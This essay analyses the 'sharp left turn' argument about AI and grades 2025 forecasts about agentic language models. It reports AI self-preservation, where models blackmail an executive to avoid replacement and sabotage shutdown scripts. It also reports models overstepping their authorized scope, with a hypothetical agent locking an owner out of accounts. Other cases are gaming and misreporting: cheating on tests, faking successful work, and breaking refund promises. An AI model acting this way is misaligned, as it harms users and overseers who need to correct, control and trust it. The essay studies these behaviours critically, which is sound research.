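In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) denies that the analogy has any bearing on AI. He explains the human leap by culture. An animal learns all its life but passes only its genes to the next generation. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments every second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion, while evolution takes a single step. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Humans therefore shot ahead once they could hand down knowledge, although individual brains had been improving smoothly.

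AI developers don't waste learning on anything like this scale. They spend most of their computing power training one large model on text that already contains much of human culture. Pope argues that a developer could repeat the human leap only by building a learner whose training signal contained nothing about human aims, giving it about a billion times as much learning as the process that built it, and then leaving it unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, from which other car makers can learn only to avoid doing the same.

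He makes a similar point about contraception. Each person's brain starts learning at birth, so people alive today did all their learning in the modern world. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two training runs on different data than like one system trained in ancient Africa and deployed in the modern world, which is how the usual story treats them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, add in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns, whereas training adjusts every weight in a model directly. They consider training closer to upbringing, which is fairly predictable. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

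In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that being able to explain one case doesn't make it irrelevant to others. He argued that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, and that nobody applies it elsewhere. In the discussion of that response, Pope was defended on the grounds that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes, so that the outcome of one is no evidence about the other. Pope is more convincing than Mowshowitz on speed, because he has identified what made the human leap sudden, and AI training lacks it. He is less convincing on aims, because his account explains why human aims ended up far from reproduction but doesn't establish that training on human feedback will produce aims that stay close to what developers want.

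Pope still thought AI could advance very fast, either by doing AI research or by seeking out its own training data. To see whether alignment would keep up, he listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected none of the advances to interfere disastrously with any of the techniques. For example, techniques for training on human feedback kept working when developers changed the balance between model size and training data. The main exception was any technique that depends on the details of a model's internal structure. One critic accepted the list but thought these advances were small and the danger lay in large ones. Pope considered self-chosen training data riskier than AI doing AI research, because a model gets its values largely from its data, and training each model on the previous model's outputs could change those values in ways no one intended.

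### Which steps need a goal-seeker

Soares intuitively treats the AI as an agent, a single thing that can use all its abilities to pursue one aim. A language model may be better described as a character that the weights portray, or as a bundle of learned skills with no aim except the one in the prompt. How plausible each step of his argument is depends on which description we use.

| Step | A single goal-seeker | A character | A bundle of skills |
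|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tasks teach general ways of thinking | Holds | Holds, since the weights do the learning | Holds in part, where kinds of task overlap |
| 2. Competence spreads far beyond training | Holds | Holds, if the character would attempt the task | Spreads unevenly |
| 3. The aim is a free parameter | Holds, and one setting governs everything | Aims come in sets, mostly ones that people in the training text have had | Each prompt sets its own |
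| 4. Nothing pulls aims toward the developers' | Holds | Human text pulls them toward ordinary human values | Applies to each habit separately |
| 5. Constraints give way | Together, and perhaps in secret | When something evokes a different character | Where a habit's training runs out |

The differences show up if the payment agent gains full control of the shop's accounts, which it never had in training, and the owner then cancels the job. A goal-seeker that wants the payments to continue may treat the cancellation as an obstacle and use its new control to lock the owner out. A conscientious assistant character will hand the accounts back, unless its months of notes have started to read like a story about a machine that knows better than its owner. A bundle of skills will stop if the cancellation resembles those in its training, but it may not recognize a cancellation in a forwarded letter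 from the owner's lawyer and may keep charging customers.

The last two failures can do real damage, but the bundle of habits isn't working against the owner and will probably stop if the owner sends a second, plainer message. So the part of the scenario that depends most on the system being a goal-seeker is the prediction that many constraints will fail at once and that the system will hide it. Several learned habits might all fail in an unfamiliar situation, but they would have no common reason to fail in ways that keep the system running. A prompt can supply such a reason. An agent firmly instructed to keep the payments going no matter what is a goal-seeker for as long as those instructions last.

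Under the character version, alignment can also fail abruptly. The experiments with insecure code showed that a narrow change in training can alter many of a model's traits together, so alignment can fail to generalize without a leap in capability. But the change need not go in the direction Soares predicts, because training a model to be honest in a few situations could equally make it more honest in many others.

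Much of the asymmetry between capability and alignment would remain even if models did not pursue goals. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from the company Goodfire AI, attributes part of it to developers never fully understanding what they are training a model on. The labels contain errors, the software has bugs, and there are ways to score well that nobody thought of. Models gain skills despite these mistakes. If developers meant to train a model on weather records and accidentally gave it the Spanish Wikipedia, it would still learn something useful. Even a model that learns to trick its grader becomes cleverer. But far fewer of the things a model could learn would make it aligned. If raters slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable, and nothing else in its training corrects this.

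The essay adds that an AI with the right values might not get the best score. One that shared human feelings might sometimes wonder whether doing ten million calculus problems was the best use of its time, and training would then favour a model that simply did them. This is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Soares's. A model selected for doing calculus without distraction has an odd character by human standards, but that doesn't imply it would resist being switched off.

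*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* also argues that a model can correct false beliefs left over from training more easily than bad values. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with a 2. When it uses the rule to design a bridge, its figures will be inconsistent, and it can track down the error. Now suppose it has learned to be kind but also to make users depend on it. If it notices this, it will judge the habit by its existing values, including the bad one, and there will be no inconsistent figures to reveal the mistake.

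The essay presents this as something a goal-pursuing mind does for itself, but a bundle of skills can get much of the same benefit from a scaffold that runs tests. People can also supply the missing signal for values, for example when users complain that a chatbot flatters them and its developers retrain it. The asymmetry is therefore one of degree. Reality corrects errors of skill almost everywhere, but people have to notice errors of value and care enough to correct them.

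Westover and Khandelwal describe "alignment drift", in which AI systems become more likely to be misaligned the more often someone modifies them. In their view, random changes act like a very small reward for misalignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 50 updates has a 1% chance of damaging a model's habit of stopping when told. If nobody checks, the chance that the model still has the habit after all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%. If developers use tests to find and repair nine out of ten cases of damage, the chance is 0.999⁵⁰, about 95%. The same updates would also damage programming skill, but customers would notice that within days.

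### Is judging easier than acting?

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so an AI's understanding of what people want should generalize further than its ability to do it. His evidence includes reward models, the programs that score a language model's outputs during training, which are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they score. Language models also seem to judge ethical questions about as well as people do. Finally, an AI that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, but no such default would help an AI that is unsure how to build a bridge.

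People have preferences about things they can't do. Byrnes says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If developers can give an AI preferences like this, those preferences will cover many actions that neither the AI nor anyone else can yet carry out.

Soares had already replied to this in his 2022 post, where he wrote that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that this is no reason to think a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more willing to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes. Byrnes frames the disagreement more usefully. A robust motive to be helpful can guide an AI through a great many new situations, as Millidge says, but it is an open question whether the motive is robust or will change when the AI's ideas and options change.

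How much this question matters depends on whether the system is an agent. If it pursues a goal of its own, its knowledge of human values is just more information, as useful for deceiving people as for helping them. If it is a bundle of skills, it may have no goal that competes with that knowledge. Developers can connect a model that judges plans to a model that makes them, and have the scaffold block any plan the judge rejects. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest for bundles of skills, which Soares's argument fits least well.

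Even there, people can train the judge well only where they can tell a good result from a bad one. A judge would easily reject a plan to lock the owner out of the shop's accounts, but it might approve a rounding rule that leads to double charges six months later, because the people who rated its training examples would have approved it too. Westover and Khandelwal point out that a model rewarded through reinforcement learning for satisfying a fixed judge tends in time to find whatever mistakes the judge makes.

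One commenter on Byrnes's review offered another reason for optimism. Ev could give humans only a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from court cases, philosophy books and millions of anecdotes in which people explain how they felt. This makes a model more likely to understand what its developers mean. Byrnes did not accept that this answered his worry, which is about what happens after a change he thinks has not yet occurred.

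### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes agrees with Pope that developers should not expect AI to repeat human evolution, but he thinks Pope explained only part of the leap in human capabilities. He says scientific progress has three ingredients: people generate ideas and pass them on, select the better ones, and build new ideas on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new information. Pope's argument that language models already share in human culture covers only the passing on of ideas. An AI with that alone can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, while people decide which of its ideas are good. Byrnes expects an AI with all three ingredients to go as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge is beyond that of ancient Egypt.

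Selection is the ingredient Byrnes discusses most. In chess, the rules determine who has won, and in formal mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step. But people built nearly all of mathematics without proof assistants, because they could sense whether an idea was coherent. No comparable program can check a military strategy or a business plan. Byrnes thinks experiments alone would not make up for this, since someone has to work out which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean.

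Byrnes's version of the turn explains why alignment might fail even if the AI had no hidden aim from the beginning. He expects an AI to keep creating situations its training never covered for as long as it keeps learning and accumulating ideas. Suppose the payment agent, looking for ways to lower fees, invents a form of credit that no law mentions. Its training to obey the law is intact but no longer settles what it should do. Methods of discovery work just as well on new problems. The agent can find out by experiment whether the new form of credit lowers fees, but not whether the owner would have approved of it.

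A group of models that share notes could in principle do all this even if none of them had a lasting goal, so the capability half of Byrnes's sharp left turn doesn't require a unified goal-seeker. It does require persistence and good judgment, which are much of what people mean by agency. Byrnes also distinguishes the turn from AI doing AI research. The human counterpart of AI doing AI research would have been early humans breeding cleverer children, whereas people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, as a redacted METR study reportedly claimed, that would not by itself be a sharp left turn in Byrnes's sense.

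In January 2025, Byrnes judged that no publicly available model had the full set to any significant degree. His main reason was that the results of their selection did not accumulate. A language model could correct a mistake, but the correction lasted only while it was in the context window, whereas scientists' corrections carry over into the next edition of the textbook.

By late 2026, models can clearly generate ideas, though METR found that these weren't always useful when it had models design tests. Models are good at selecting among ideas where something outside the model can check the answer, as in programming and formal mathematics, but still poor at it elsewhere. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that they barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check.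 A system will have trouble improving on its own if it can't tell its good work from its bad work, or if it doesn't try.

Accumulation is the weakest of the three. Agents can keep notes between sessions, but a model that reads its own earlier mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, so its notes can accumulate errors as well as knowledge. The most direct evidence comes from METR's experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, in which people gained more from extra money than the AI systems did. If the systems' ideas had built on one another without limit, they should have kept making progress as spending rose.

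Ideas do accumulate across generations of models, because companies train new models partly on the outputs of older ones. People and programs choose which outputs to keep, so the models are not yet doing this alone. This selection may work less well for values than for skills. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, reports that if an older model is misaligned, removing its visibly bad outputs may not be enough, because the unwanted trait can survive in subtler patterns. The trait can then stay hidden until something triggers it, or appear in one new model but not another. This resembles the route that Pope considered riskier.

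By Byrnes's criteria, the turn has not happened, and the good behaviour of today's models does not show how they would behave after it. The turn may not come as a surprise, however, because Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, taking perhaps a couple of years, though he expects people to waste that time.

### Can evidence count against it?

In a critique of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barnett and colleagues object that views like Soares's cannot be shown to be wrong before the predicted disaster. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training did not include, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. The book argues that an AI's friendly manner is weak evidence of its aims, because training produced that manner and many different aims could lie behind it. Barnett and colleagues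 reply that one could say the same about a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, but nobody should believe they are without a specific reason.

They also go through the book's examples of bad behaviour, which include blackmail in a test scenario, cheating on programming tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". All of these seem to them human rather than alien, which fits the view of the assistant as a character learned from human text. But one reader answered that a person who suddenly became superintelligent could be very dangerous too, so human-like aims are only partly reassuring. Another reader defended arguments from logic, on the grounds that if some behaviour is possible only for very capable systems, its absence in weaker ones proves little.

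The charge is partly fair. Soares wrote in 2022 that he would discount improving scores, so he did not invent that excuse afterwards. But he described the evidence he would accept too vaguely for a forecaster to settle a bet with it. Bad behaviour before the turn also gives little support to a theory that predicts good behaviour in that period, unless the theory predicted that particular kind of bad behaviour.

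Victoria Krakovna and colleagues divide the scenario into three separate claims: capabilities will generalize to many fields, alignment techniques that used to work will then fail, and people will be unable to intervene because they either don't notice in time or can't find a remedy. The capabilities don't have to generalize all together or abruptly. According to a later review of this breakdown, AI could cause a catastrophe even if progress was gradual and no technique suddenly stopped working, as long as alignment was inadequate and people failed to step in. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's post, adds that he was describing a particular mechanism. A supporter has to show more than that models have so far gained skills faster than good values.

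Barnett and colleagues most emphasize that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released them, found problems and fixed them. This is good evidence that people can correct the present kind of AI system, but it is the kind of evidence Soares said he would discount. It still counts against the view that today's models would already be hard to control, and it is some evidence against the claim that people can't intervene, because OpenAI intervened many times.

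Companies' own assessments of their models' alignment are weaker evidence than they appear. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, would lead a reader to expect Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to be very well aligned, but that in practice the models often seemed misaligned. For example, they repeatedly made work look successful when it was not. Soares would discount the favourable ratings, and this evidence gives others reason to discount them somewhat too. The models' behaviour fits the argument that training improves whatever its graders can see. It doesn't require a hidden aim, and it appeared without any sudden leap in ability.

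GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests, which also fits Soares's hypothesis. At least in those tests, a more capable model was less faithful to what its users wanted. Soares had not said that he would discount failures of this kind, so they count as evidence, but the evidence is weak because a model that has learned to seek high scores would cheat whether or not a sharp left turn was coming.

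In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Its capabilities had outpaced its alignment by enough to stop the release. Unlike the dangerous system in Soares's scenario, which passes its tests and fails afterwards, Astra failed during testing. It is unclear from the report whether the model exceeded its authority to pursue an aim of its own or because it had a habit of finishing tasks by any available means. The decision is better evidence about whether people can intervene. OpenAI noticed the problem before release and held the model back, which counts against that part of Soares's scenario, though commercial pressure might lead another company to decide differently.

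*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why even many such catches would leave this question largely open. People can still find out what current models are doing by reading their work. Some transcripts are long enough that another model's help is useful, but people can in principle understand everything in them. The misaligned characters that researchers have found so far mostly wrote out their bad reasons in plain language. Developers can train such a model until the bad reasoning disappears from its text, but they can't yet be sure whether they have removed the motive or only its written expression. As long as people can follow the work, they can check the behaviour directly and don't need to know which. Once a model's work becomes too hard to follow, developers will have to rely on its reasons being good.

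## How have forecasts based on agent intuitions fared?

In 2025, several people made predictions about AI that depended on how much language models would behave like agents. Doubters thought the models could not stay on task over many steps. Others expected companies to employ the models like staff, or expected the models to resist being switched off. Most of these predictions can now be scored. A correct prediction doesn't show that the assumption behind it was right, because the result may have had another cause.

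### Cole Wyeth's bet

Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, argued against short timelines in July 2025. He cited language models' poor performance at the vending-machine business and Pokémon, and believed they also played the dungeon game NetHack badly. He said that if competent agentic behaviour appeared, he would give at least a 75% chance that AI would surpass people within a few years.

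Another commenter asked Wyeth to make this precise and to exclude failures caused by poor vision, as in Pokémon, or poor motivation, as in the shop. The commenter proposed messy software jobs that take a skilled person a week and require the AI to clear up ambiguities with whoever set the job. Wyeth set a lower bar of 8 to 16 hour time horizons on realistic software tasks.

Wyeth bet Daniel Kokotajlo that METR's time horizon would level off before it reached eight hours, because he thought tasks of roughly that length would require a model to build up a detailed understanding of an unfamiliar problem. After Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly five hours, he wrote that he would probably lose. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours, and he conceded, still surprised by the number. He now considers very short timelines more likely than not, though he says this one measure is not his main reason.

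The bet relied on a shaky measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. It adds that the topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 reached down to five hours, and a result that low would have left the bet open. The outcome also depended on the required reliability. *My picture of the present in AI*, from 2026, puts the 80% time horizon of the best public models at a little over an hour, so Wyeth would still have been ahead if the two men had bet on 80% reliability.

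Other evidence suggests that he would also have lost a fairer bet on well-specified software tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, a newer test of long programming tasks from METR and the research group Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one MirrorCode task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch estimate that a person would need two to 17 weeks. No model could yet complete the hardest MirrorCode tasks.

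Wyeth attributed his error to underestimating how far reasoning models could scale. He had also doubted that techniques for predicting text would work for long series of decisions. His failed assumption was therefore mostly about training. A commenter had told him in July 2025 that reinforcement learning on tasks with tools had only started to work in late 2024, and that models trained in 2026 would give the first reasonable view of what it could do. The commenter's forecast, which didn't address whether the models were agents, held up better than Wyeth's.

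### The shop and the game, with later models

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small, real store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. Wyeth's remark that a high-school student would have done better seems fair.

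Results were different even then in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the business. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its runs with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the simulation ended with $844. But the model could not be relied on to keep the business running. Its results varied enormously, and some runs collapsed after it misunderstood when a delivery was due.

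By December 2025, with newer Claude models in charge, the real shop rarely had a week in which it lost money. This was partly because Anthropic had improved the scaffold, giving the system better records of its customers and costs and making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Staff could still talk it into bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, until somebody objected. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a newer version of the simulation, where the prompt told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. One of its methods was to promise customers refunds and not pay them.

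Language models finished Pokémon sooner. Wyeth discounted the run by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because its developer had adjusted the scaffold during the game, but Google also reported a second run with a fixed scaffold, which took about 400 hours, compared with a few dozen for a person. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in about a third as many steps as o3 had taken. The scaffolds helped the models a lot, for example by keeping maps and reading positions from the game's memory. Wyeth still considered this help a serious qualification, and it is one if the question is whether the weights alone can play. But a forecast of what companies will be able to sell should include the scaffold, because it is part of the product.

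### Did the models lack ability or motivation?

A model that gives away its stock may be unable to run a shop, or it may not be trying to make a profit. People disagreed about which of these explained the failures of 2025. Anthropic partly blamed the model's training as a helpful assistant, which it said made the model too willing to grant requests. On this view, the model was good at helping people, which the experiment didn't measure.

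Wyeth suspected that this was an excuse. He argued that if the models had failed only because they had the wrong aims, they should have looked like competent agents doing something nobody had asked for. In Pokémon they just got stuck. He allowed that they might not want to win, but they weren't seeking power either, so they didn't seem to want anything. He also rejected the idea that being easy to fool is separate from agency, because a long chain of reasoning produces many bad arguments, and a system that can be swayed by other people's bad arguments will probably fall for its own.

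He also noticed that two popular beliefs supported each other. People said that models did badly because alignment was unsolved and the models didn't care about the task, and that models behaved well because they weren't yet capable enough for the sharp left turn. Anyone who uses both explanations freely can keep believing that dangerous AI is close whatever the models do.

A third explanation was that nobody had trained the models for such work. One of Wyeth's opponents found it impressive that Claude could play Pokémon at all, since its training had probably included nothing similar. Wyeth answered that companies had been talking about agents for years and must have been trying to build them, and that a general agent should be able to handle tasks outside its training.

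The later results suggest different explanations for the two cases. Nothing in Pokémon competes with winning, so a model that walks in circles there lacks the ability either to see the screen properly or to remember where it has been. In the shop, a trained habit of pleasing customers conflicted with making a profit. Opus 4.6 acted ruthlessly when given a ruthless prompt, which suggests that the aim made a large difference, but it was also a much stronger model. A fairer test would run one model in the same shop under two prompts, one asking it to satisfy customers and the other to make money. Everitt and colleagues ran a similar test with block towers, and encouragement helped a little but left most of the shortfall.

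It matters to forecasters whether a model fails at a task because it lacks the motive or the ability. A new prompt or a little training can supply a missing motive within weeks, and performance will then jump, whereas a missing ability has usually taken at least a new generation of models to supply.

### Ruthenis's "bear case"

Thane Ruthenis raised more detailed doubts in *A Bear Case* in March 2025. Ruthenis expected, with about 80% confidence, that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. The argument depends on defining agency as staying on target even when a task becomes very complex to describe using the patterns a model has memorized. On this account, language models solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, and close variants of those problems. Training gives them more patterns, so they "fool people for longer" without getting better at staying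 on target.

| Prediction, March 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning will not carry over much beyond tasks that are easy to check | Largely right so far |
| Software agents will keep breaking down once a program is complex enough | Too pessimistic, at least where tests can check the work |
| Simply making models larger will bring nothing fundamentally new, even with GPT-6 | Hard to score, because developers scaled up reinforcement learning as well |
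| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, will probably fall by the end of 2025 | It fell later than that |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Hard to defend in mathematics |
| Companies that replace staff with AI too eagerly will lose to those that don't | No clear evidence |
| Language models will still be tools, with no AGI from this approach, by the 2030s | Open |

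The first prediction has done best. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems that, by March 2026, had completed software tasks that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. A program can easily check the results of these tasks, and for such tasks Redwood Research tentatively put the 50% time horizon at a month or more. Models were still doing poorly on work that is hard to check.

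The same results count against the account of agency behind the prediction. Some of the tasks had no published solution on the internet, so the models can't have retrieved one. A defender could reply that the models were still combining known patterns, since a compiler is made of familiar parts. But if combining known patterns can produce software that represents months of work, the models' supposed inability to stay on target doesn't limit them in the way Ruthenis expected.

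*A Bear Case* also argued that if language models had even the beginnings of real agency, the crudest scaffold of early 2023 would have brought it out. That inference looks wrong in hindsight, because a scaffold can only bring out abilities that a model gained in training. GPT-4 often repeated an action that had just failed, while later models rarely did, and the main difference between them was their training.

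Ruthenis had cautioned that if AI solved mathematics, the consequences would be impossible to estimate and the other predictions might no longer hold. In September 2026, QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch, which runs the test, declared that tier exhausted. This doesn't amount to solving mathematics, since the problems have known answers. But together with the solution of a Millennium Prize Problem that Noam Brown described, it is close enough that Ruthenis's caveat should now apply.

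### Passing the test without being able to do the job

Ruthenis disagreed with Wyeth about METR's graph. In 2025, he said he would bet on a horizon of at least eight hours by 2027, and thought it might come in early 2026, as it did. But he said this would not mean much, because a company still could not give the model a software engineer's job and the contents of the engineer's computer and reliably get a day's work out of it. He expected performance on real work to improve more slowly and fall further behind test performance.

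This forecast has held up fairly well. In March 2026, METR reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* that maintainers of real software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. An earlier METR study found that none of four changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed their tests were acceptable, though four is too few to establish a trend. Coding agents at OpenAI are not yet doing day-long work reliably either, and they fail at most of the longer tasks that staff give them.

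The gap has at least two possible explanations, and only the first concerns agency. Ruthenis's explanation is that models lose their way as a task accumulates details that no pattern covers. The other is that they lack knowledge specific to the job. One commenter in the same discussions, who was also sceptical of language models, proposed a way to tell which long tasks they would manage. If Alice left halfway through a task and Bob, a clever newcomer, could take over after a short conversation and a look at her notes, a future model could probably do the whole task. If Bob would need months to learn how the company's software fits together and who knows what, the model probably could not.

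Almost all of the tasks in METR's suite and MirrorCode are the kind Bob could take over from written notes, but much office work is not. The commenter's distinction therefore predicts both the long horizons and the disappointing results at work, whether or not the model has goals. Ruthenis objected, correctly, that real tasks are rarely so clean, and that someone in the middle of one often can't tell which details the next person will need. Deciding what to write down for Bob is a skill that depends on knowing what the project is for.

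Kokotajlo and Ruthenis agreed that general skill at long tasks was the source of their disagreement. Kokotajlo thought the models had been gaining this skill for years and would gain more from training on many varied tasks. Ruthenis expected training to extend the models' horizons by a fixed amount each time, at a steeply rising cost, without the models ever learning a compact method that works at any length. Longer horizons are consistent with both positions as long as spending also grows quickly. If spending levelled off, horizons should keep growing for some time on Kokotajlo's view and nearly stop growing on Ruthenis's.

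### Agents in the workforce

Sam Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that ChatGPT would go from being very smart to doing things in the real world, such as filling in forms and booking hotels. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

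The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, concluded a year later that none of this had happened. Coding agents had become very good, and the industry had assumed that agents would become as good at other kinds of work, but no equivalent appeared. In one of Newport's examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained of "overpredictions" and said it would be more accurate to speak of the decade of the agent.

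The mistaken assumption came from how people work. A person who can plan and carry out a month of programming can also book a hotel, because people use the same general abilities for both. But the models had learned to program in a text environment where tests report failures, and much less of their training resembled using a property website. One reader of Newport's essay added that companies worked on coding agents because they offer employers obvious savings, while a booking agent mainly benefits consumers. Both explanations are probably right, and neither requires the models to lack goals.

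Newport was a little harsh on Altman, who had written only that agents "may" arrive. He was also judging a single year, and another reader argued that agents had gone from barely useful to quite competent in that time. By August 2026, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%. The first half of Altman's forecast therefore came true late. The second half, read as a claim about companies in general, still has little support. However, companies often take years to reorganize around a new technology, and the models may already be better than these figures reflect.

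### *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, was more cautious about that year than Altman was. It predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and that companies would still find uses for them. Wyeth thought even this was too generous when he reread it that July, because people were not saving days of work by delegating to agents, and a METR study had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers. Others thought the description fitted well, and it was vague enough to allow both readings.

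AI 2027 forecast that agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by the middle of 2025. The best scores with one attempt per problem were about 75% at that time and reached about 81% in December. Companies also advertised scores of 80% to 84% by giving a model several attempts at each problem. One commenter objected that solving a problem in one of eight attempts doesn't show that the model could have picked out the correct solution.

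The target itself may have been unfair. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored as low as 84%.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Kokotajlo had already said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, though not dramatically so. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in early 2028. This calculation assumes the delay stays proportional,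 but most of the scenario's growth comes later, when AI speeds up research.

The grades provide little evidence about agent intuitions because the predictions for 2025 concerned benchmarks, revenue and how people would use the products, which an observer could extrapolate from 2024 without deciding whether a model wants anything. The scenario depends on that question only in its account of late 2027, when a system called Agent-4 has acquired aims of its own and works against its developers. The rough accuracy of the earlier predictions is not a reason to give that account more credence.

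### Blackmail and shutdown

The oldest prediction based on thinking of AI as an agent is that it will resist being switched off. In 2025, two sets of experiments seemed to confirm it.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial because it placed the secret next to the threat and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

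Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This complicates the explanation that the models were completing an obvious plot, because we would expect a model knowingly playing along with a test to blackmail more often when it wrote that it was in one. The model could still have been portraying a character for whom the events were real, which the character account predicts it would do in any convincing story.

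The second set came from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The models it tested worked through simple mathematics problems, and partway through they received a warning that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. With no instruction about the shutdown, o3 disabled it in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt told o3 to allow itself to be shut down, it still disabled the shutdown in 7 of 100.

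Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the setup in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The prompt told the models to finish all the problems and to accept a shutdown that would make this impossible, without saying which mattered more. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the assigned work and showed no sign of concern for its own survival. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved, Gemini and the two OpenAI models they tried no longer resisted.

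Unusually for this debate, these two explanations make different predictions. If someone clarified the instructions, a system pursuing the goal it was given would stop resisting at once, but a system that wanted to survive would have no reason to stop unless it was hiding its aim. The reanalysis clearly favours the explanation that those models were pursuing the goal they were given. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, tested more models and many more wordings, with mixed results. Clearer instructions usually helped, but in some conditions a model sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models also obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their most authoritative instructions. Neither explanation predicts that, and it looks more like an uneven set of learned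 habits.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had warned against reading too much into such tests in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this for an invented name, but she may have been signing for the water and then for the bird. Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of the signs followed prompts from the teachers. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in the AI research: reliance on striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, and the use of words such as "wants" and "schemes" with no theory of what they meant.

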